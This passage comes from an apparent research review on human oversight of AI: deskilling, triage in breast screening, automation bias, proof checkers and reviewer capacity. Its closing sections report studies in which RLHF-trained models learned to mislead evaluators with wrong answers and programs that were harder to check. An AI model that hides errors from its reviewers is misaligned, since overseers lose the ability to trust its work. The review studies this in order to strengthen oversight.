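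Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have already got worse at working without it. For example, if using AI had reduced the unaided performance of the COLO-DETECT doctors by a fifth, they would have found about 1.51 adenomas per colonoscopy before they had AI, and the 1.56 they found with it would be almost no improvement. There is no evidence that this happened. Zhou objects that the argument depends on whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before, and if unaided performance stays steady, as it did in Norway and Japan, the benefit in the trials is real.

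### Learning with AI from the start

To test more directly whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, researchers can teach them something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers used Python regularly but had never used Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone could search the web during the tasks and took a quiz without AI afterwards.

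The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if AI had no effect. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

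The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Programmers without AI had more practice with errors, since they ran into a median of three during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six patterns of use among 24 members of the AI group.

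| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

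The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. This suggests that people can still learn while using AI if they use it to understand the work. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been better or keener learners to begin with.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show what happens over a career. The programmers also had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job. On the other hand, the assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window. A current coding agent needs much less input from the user, so people may learn even less from working with one.

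Other studies also suggest the effect depends on what AI replaces. In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and they asked for it more often when it was cheaper (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. The contests may select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

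AI designed for teaching can help beginners. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to grade breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study in Poland, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who had learned without it. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference.

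*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that in learning experiments, AI often improves people's immediate performance but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or worse. It adds that nobody has measured whether this is happening across whole workforces.

### Does judging proposals require practice in producing them?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that Bainbridge's worry about plant operators also applies to people who delegate work to AI agents and then have to oversee them. A programmer who has spent years fixing their own mistakes knows where mistakes tend to occur. If reviewers need that experience, a company that lets AI write all its code will eventually run short of people who can check it.

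Shen and Tamkin come closest to testing this. They randomly assigned people to write code with or without AI, and those who worked without it were later better at finding errors. But the researchers had not planned the comparison between types of question, and the participants answered a quiz instead of reviewing AI-written code. They were also learning something new, so the result is weak evidence about whether experienced reviewers would get worse if they stopped programming.

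The colonoscopy studies measure how well doctors search for growths, so they don't test whether using AI makes doctors worse at checking its marks. Deciding whether a spot marked by AI is an adenoma is a different task, and doctors who use AI get plenty of practice at it. They could become better at rejecting false marks while becoming worse at finding growths the AI has not marked.

A loss of skill would be hard to notice while the AI was working. Suppose an AI marks 90% of adenomas, a doctor searching alone finds 75%, and they miss adenomas independently. If the doctor accepts every correct mark, together they find 97.5%. If the doctor's own detection rate then falls to 60%, together they still find 96%. A clinic would probably not notice that 1.5-point drop, even though it means 60% more missed adenomas.

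Reviewers may not need to produce the work themselves to judge it well. In the experiment with AI-written assertions, more experienced programmers were no better at recognising wrong ones. Radiologists don't produce scans, but they learn to judge them by reading many and finding out which patients had cancer. Practice in judging might therefore be enough if reviewers find out when they were wrong. Many reviewers of machine proposals rarely find out, especially when they have rejected a good one.

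Surveys of confidence can't settle the question, because confidence is a poor measure of ability, as the experiment with assertions showed. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), for example, surveyed people about their confidence in solving problems and in checking AI's answers. For complex tasks in the last round, the figures were 63.6% for solving and 59.1% for checking.

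A better test would randomly assign experts to three groups. One would keep producing work, another would judge AI proposals and learn the results, and the third would judge them without learning the results. After several months, all three groups would screen the same proposals, some with known faults. Without such a test, employers have little basis for deciding how much practice their reviewers need. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how organisations should maintain that competence when AI does the routine work.

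## Which ways of dividing the work improve the result?

Breast screening programmes have found more cancers with less reading by using an AI score to decide which mammograms get the most attention. Simply showing experts a machine's prediction has worked less well, even when the prediction is good.

### Using a score to decide how many people look

Triage means using a machine's score to decide which items get full, light or no human review. The largest randomised test of triage is the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score and two read those with a high score. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the images.

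About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader each, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Every 100 women therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction close to the 44% fall in workload that the trial measured.

The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with the detection rates that Sánchez reports. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

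| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described these results as "fewer missed cancer cases" because the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, but that difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed.

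The higher sensitivity also needs careful reading, because the trial calculates sensitivity as the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so finding a harmless cancer raises it too. The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group. If all of these would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to fewer than 20, but they fell only to 82. Most of the extra cancers were probably ones that a later screening would have found, or that would never have harmed the patient. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths or how many women received treatment they didn't need.

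*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but AI software tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had already called the mammogram normal. It gave no prediction for the rest.

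After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without it. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and some used it for those tagged normal but switched to other software for the rest. The unadjusted figures with and without AI are 6.4 and 6.0 cancers and 44.5 and 38.4 recalls, so the adjustment changed a clearly higher recall rate with AI to a slightly lower one.

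The count of alerts is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the adjustment. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts radiologists rejected. More than half of the adjusted gain came from abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, some of which would never have spread.

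PRAIM also shows that an hour of radiologists' time finds far more cancers when spent on alerts than on mammograms tagged normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group. At the average of 39 seconds each, reading all of these once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. Reading the alerts, at a median of 99 seconds each, took about 18 minutes per cancer. The average time per alert is probably longer than the median, but the difference would still be very large.

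Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that AI had tagged normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists would also have found it easier to stay alert, since 1.6% of the remaining mammograms showed cancer, compared with 0.6% of all mammograms.

Another prospective study removed about two thirds of mammograms from human reading, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the British GEMINI study, which added AI as an extra reader. Eisemann and colleagues describe ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists.

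| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader for lower-risk mammograms (MASAI) | +29% | +8% | −44% |
| Alert after a "normal" reading (PRAIM) | +18% | −2.5% | unchanged |
| No reader for low-risk mammograms | +15% | +15% | about −67% |
| AI as an extra reader (GEMINI) | higher | +11% | +6% |
| AI in place of one reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | +4% | −4% | about −50% |

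These rows can't be used to rank the arrangements, because the programmes differed in their patients, software and usual standard of reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also argues that the workload saving depends on the cut-off the operator chooses, since a higher cut-off sends fewer mammograms to people. A cut-off that works in one place may fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate Google's system when they ran it at 12 British sites.

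### Why a good prediction did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They did this with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates was even more accurate, so access to the AI should have helped.

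Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though seeing a prediction reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

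log-odds of final estimate = d × log-odds of own estimate + b × evidence from the AI,

where the odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has a b and d of 1. The radiologists had a d of 0.88 and a b of only 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to divide the odds by ten. The correct new estimate is 9%, but a radiologist with a b of 0.26 stops at about 35%.

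Giving good evidence too little weight reduces its benefit but can't make anyone worse on average. The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the image estimates a 60% probability, while the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence becomes more suspicious, because 30% is above the 10% average. But a lower estimate based on the same shadow is usually a reason to become less suspicious. This mistake would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases.

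The finding can be true even though radiologists followed planted errors in the experiments. Someone who gives an AI a quarter of the weight it deserves will miss much of the benefit of its correct advice, but its errors will still lead them to make some new mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If a miss was very costly, radiologists would decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. This split would produce fewer wrong decisions than having radiologists read every case, and would save about $4.90 of the $10 that each human reading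 costs.

No hospital has tested that plan, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, and an error shared by the whole profession would count as correct.

PRAIM's software avoided the harmful situation by giving no prediction when it was uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar idea with clinicians. On cases where the AI's prediction was wrong, they were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% when they always saw the prediction and 62% when the AI withheld some predictions. But they missed more conditions when the AI withheld predictions, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing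 was wrong.

### When people and AI together beat either alone

Radiology might be unusual, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many tasks. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

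The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same experiment show this pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
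| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot fake reviews, for example, have no good way to decide when to overrule an AI that usually spots them.

Combinations of people and AI did worst on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers, which is what screening involves. They did better on tasks where people created something, although that gain could be due to chance. Almost all the experiments left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's answer, and only three gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

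Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. Human audits of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

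The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the combination. Researchers learn which was better only from the results, and when results are noisy, the higher score is usually due partly to chance. An organisation that must choose in advance will sometimes choose wrongly. But this unfairness can't explain large losses like the one on hotel reviews.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

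An expert who writes down a verdict before seeing the machine's advice has to examine the item, and that verdict is independent evidence. The record also shows how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one, which nobody can work out if the expert sees the advice from the start.

This helped more in some tests than in others. It did little for the radiologists in Milan but helped Kunar's participants find rare cancers. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read each case without AI and then with it, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

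PRAIM suggests that the steps after the first judgement matter more than the order alone. Its software interrupted radiologists only when they had called a mammogram normal and the AI considered it highly suspicious. The interruption showed them a specific place to re-examine, and it occurred for fewer than 1% of mammograms. This kept the AI's suspicions from influencing the first judgement, but not its "normal" tags, which radiologists could see before they started reading. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that these tags may have made radiologists less likely to recall a woman.

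Requiring a person's approval is a much weaker measure, because people can click "approve" without thinking, whereas a reviewer who must enter a verdict at least has to choose one. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for reviewing scientific literature that stops at three points until the researcher approves the AI's work. After about 15 minutes, 35% of the 63 users reported high trust in the AI's summaries without further checking. This figure reflects what users said, not whether they overlooked errors, but it shows how a compulsory check could become a formality.

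The main drawbacks are time and irritation. Islam and colleagues cite research in which making people think before they accepted an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but people liked those systems less. If every item needs two decisions, the method may use up the time the machine saves, so it makes most sense for items where a miss would be serious.

### Planting known errors

Airport X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and tells the screeners whether they spotted them. A company could do the same with machine proposals by adding some it knows are faulty.

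Planting errors among the proposals makes faults more common, and people tend to miss fewer targets when they see them more often. If 10,000 proposals contain 10 serious faults, adding 100 planted ones raises the share with a fault from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Planted errors also provide feedback that ordinary work lacks, because reviewers can be shown the ones they missed.

The planted items also measure sensitivity under real working conditions, as the added mammograms did in the Boston hospital experiment. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted items, their true sensitivity is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%.

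Planting 100 faulty proposals among 10,000 real ones adds only 1% to the workload, but a reviewer who expects more faults will also raise more false alarms. If the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, someone has to investigate about 100 more sound proposals. The company also needs a reliable way to remove every planted proposal, so that a planted security hole approved by a reviewer never reaches users.

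The greatest difficulty in planting faults among AI proposals is choosing realistic ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted faults, which would make their measured sensitivity too high. Planted faults also cover only the kinds that somebody thought of, and a new model may make mistakes of kinds nobody has seen before. The evidence for the method comes mainly from research into rare targets, so a company that adopts it should check whether reviewers also catch more of the real faults.

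### Independent second readers

A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each finds 80% of cancers and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. Recalling every woman either reader flags would catch 96% of cancers but raise false alarms on almost 10% of healthy women. Many screening programmes therefore send disagreements to a meeting of radiologists, who decide whether to recall the woman.

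That step is important when the second reader is an AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which pooled earlier studies, found that replacing one reader with AI left detection about the same, but its effect on recalls varied widely. In one case, recalls rose by 90%. The largest increases came from studies that counted a mammogram as suspicious if either the AI or the radiologist flagged it.

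The readers also need to work separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD couldn't see the AI's results. A missing mark therefore couldn't reassure them. MASAI's radiologists saw the marks, and the trial can't show whether they would have done better without them.

A person and an AI may make a better pair than two people because their errors have different causes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, mixed groups of doctors and AI models were the most accurate for this reason. Pairing two copies of one model would help much less, just as pooling chemists' ratings can't remove a prejudice they all share.

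### Working without the machine

Regular unaided work might preserve skills that experts would otherwise lose. It would also show whether those skills are declining.

Nobody has properly tested whether alternating between work with and without AI protects experts' unaided skill. The Polish colonoscopy clinics came close by accident, because their doctors already alternated between days with and without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating wasn't enough to prevent it. But a change in patients could also have caused it, in which case the study isn't evidence for or against alternating.

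Rotation also puts patients at risk. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic with the same results worked without AI one day in ten, it would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients per 1,000 than if it used AI every day. Practising on recorded examinations with known results would take up doctors' time but wouldn't put patients at risk. Doctors would practise spotting adenomas, but not moving the camera.

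### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a machine can fully take over part of the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, together with a version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes both in *The Mathocalypse*.

The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which each point in a network gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. In some networks a colouring can satisfy nearly all the rules, and in others no colouring satisfies more than a few. The proof shows that, with enough colours, telling these two kinds of network apart is NP-hard, which means a fast method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe have no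 fast solution.

To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so specialists no longer have to search a long argument for gaps. The program's accuracy doesn't drop as the work goes on or when errors are rare, and it checks proofs written by people and by AIs in the same way.

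Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, someone might write the colouring rules so that several colours at one end could go with the same colour at the other. Researchers proved that version in the 1990s, so Lean would accept a correct proof of an old result under the new name. Or someone might define "NP-hard" without requiring the translation from one problem to another to be fast. The translation could then solve the original problem itself, which would make the statement easy to prove and worthless.

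The definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so checking them takes far less reading. Experts can also test the definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them, or by having a second person write the statement independently and using Lean to check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, which would show if the conclusion had been assumed as one of them. Many people are willing to do this work for a famous conjecture, but there may be no one willing to do it for a minor result.

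Lean also can't assess whether a theorem matters. It would accept a million correct but pointless statements about arithmetic. Researchers cared about the Unique Games Conjecture because of its consequences. One concerns dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Since the 1990s, a fast method has guaranteed at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. An expert is also needed to judge whether the proof contains ideas that others can use. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that its construction is completely new.

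Programmers can use the same approach when they can specify exactly what a program should do. A checker can then prove that the code meets the specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification is right. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions were doing a small version of that task, and they missed about half of the wrong ones. The approach doesn't work for molecules or mammograms, because nobody can write a formal specification whose proof would show that a drug works or that a patient is healthy.

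## Can humans serve as final judges of what advanced AI systems produce?

When no proof checker can verify an AI's work, many plans rely on a final judge, a person who must approve the work before it takes effect. People can do this job if they have enough time and some way to test the work. They do it much less well when they have to judge the work by how convincing it looks, and training can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing.

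### Where people have the last word

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

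These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed them (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*).

Awareness is weak protection against automation bias. In one of the radiology experiments, a video about AI's weaknesses did not clearly change how radiologists used its advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many items each reviewer must check per hour.

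The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

AI developers also depend on human approval in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. An error that many raters share can therefore affect answers that no rater sees. Raters can also be as inconsistent as the medicinal chemists were. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority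 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

People also sign off on AI-written code and research. At the company that doubled its output of code, reviewers often approved code without comment. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes an unusually detailed disclosure of how AI was used in the research. AI agents wrote the specifications and all the code, ran the experiments, and checked every citation. The author proposed the ideas, reviewed each specification and the results of every stage, and took responsibility for the paper. Readers can't tell from such a disclosure how many of the agents' mistakes the review would have caught.

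### Does adding a person make a flawed system acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that people are generally bad at the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake with software that estimates a defendant's risk, often overriding its recommendations to release people and so detaining more of them.

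Green's more serious objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a bad system seem safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used in sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, but allowed the program as long as judges kept their discretion and saw a list of its known problems. Green replies that if the program was too unreliable to use without a judge, the court needed evidence that judges would correct its errors, and there was little. Human oversight also makes the official who approved a decision look responsible when something goes wrong, although agency leaders chose the software and set the working conditions.

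Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. These requirements seem reasonable even to someone less pessimistic about reviewers than Green. Human review sometimes works. Green mentions child welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the breast screening programmes found more cancers when radiologists worked with AI. A survey of policies also can't show how many flawed systems governments would have rejected without a promise of human oversight.

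Even when software makes fewer mistakes, there are good reasons to keep people as judges. Officials can respond to circumstances that an algorithm's designers never considered, such as a fact about a defendant that nobody entered into the program. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement to be fair to individuals.

On some questions, human judgement also partly defines the right answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of myeloma, a blood cancer. For a diagnosis, a certain kind of plasma cell must make up at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow, but experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. Gitau argues that neither side is simply wrong, because the profession has never fully written down its standard. An AI's accuracy on such a task therefore measures how often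 it agrees with the experts who labelled the images.

Accountability is another reason to keep humans as final judges. Gitau quotes the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and notes that the law has not settled whether the doctor, the developer or the hospital is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. But being accountable for a decision doesn't make someone good at finding errors. An organisation that wants both has to give the accountable person enough time and information to spot and reject bad proposals.

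### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 items a day, and a person must approve each one. At five minutes each, a day's items take about 833 hours to review, so the organisation needs about 104 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day.

If reviewers screen 10,000 items a day and 1% are harmful, there are 100 harmful items a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of these let 10 through, and reviewers who catch 60% let 40 through. If they also wrongly stop 5% of the harmless items, someone has to deal with 495 false alarms a day.

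An organisation with only ten reviewers could give each item 29 seconds. Radiologists read many mammograms about that quickly, but mammograms all show the same part of the body, and the reader is looking for a few familiar signs. Nobody can check a research report in 29 seconds. The reviewers could instead triage, spending five minutes on each of 960 items and leaving the other 9,040 to an automated check. Humans would then no longer be the final check on most of the output.

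A better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the share of harmful items fell to 0.1% but output grew to 100,000 items a day, there would still be 100 harmful items a day, and reading everything would take about 1,042 people. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the harmful items because of the prevalence effect.

### When an AI learns what reviewers approve

The medical and chemical experiments leave out an important feature of advanced AI, which is training on human approval. A tumour doesn't become harder to see because radiologists overlooked similar tumours last year, and docking software ranks molecules by estimated binding energy, regardless of chemists' opinions. RLHF, by contrast, rewards a model for answers that people approve. It discourages mistakes that raters notice, but the ones they miss can earn as much reward as correct answers.

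Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and that 80% of these mistakes are obvious and 20% are subtle. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, they catch 76% of all mistakes, and the mistakes they miss make up 2.4% of the model's answers.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share of mistakes caught | Wrong answers approved, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
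| Before training | 8% | 2% | 76% | 2.4% |
| Training removes obvious mistakes | 1% | 2% | 43% | 1.7% |
| Training also adds subtle mistakes | 1% | 4% | 34% | 3.3% |

In the second row, the reviewers catch a smaller share of the mistakes, but their users are better off. In the third row, the model makes half as many mistakes as before training, yet more of them get through. A fall in reviewers' sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that a model has become more misleading. To test whether it has, researchers have to compare similar mistakes before and after training.

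In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and showed evaluators answers from before and after RLHF training, without telling them which was which.

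The researchers rewarded the story model using a predictor of human judgment, based either on how people had judged similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | All judgements that were wrong, before | After |
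|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect the model making fewer easy mistakes. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

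The story results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The model that assigned the rewards was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check the answer.

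Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but the original problem did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the first result. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions.

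Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the lack of information was realistic, since people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. That is often true of reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the model should also have to answer without the story. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the evidence, but we can infer little from it about training in which both do.

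The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problems, and a length limit may have encouraged dense programs. Still, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. With only ten evaluators, the result was barely statistically significant, although nine of the ten made more errors after the training.

Other studies have also found that ratings and misleading answers rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a shopping test set, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but deceptive. Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them, but they dispute how large the effect is in ordinary training.

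### Can AI help the judge?

A common reply is that another AI can point out mistakes to the people judging. In 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of AI-generated code for human reviewers. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), such critiques helped people find flaws but sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

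In debate, a method researchers proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still recognise the better case. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer that may be wrong.

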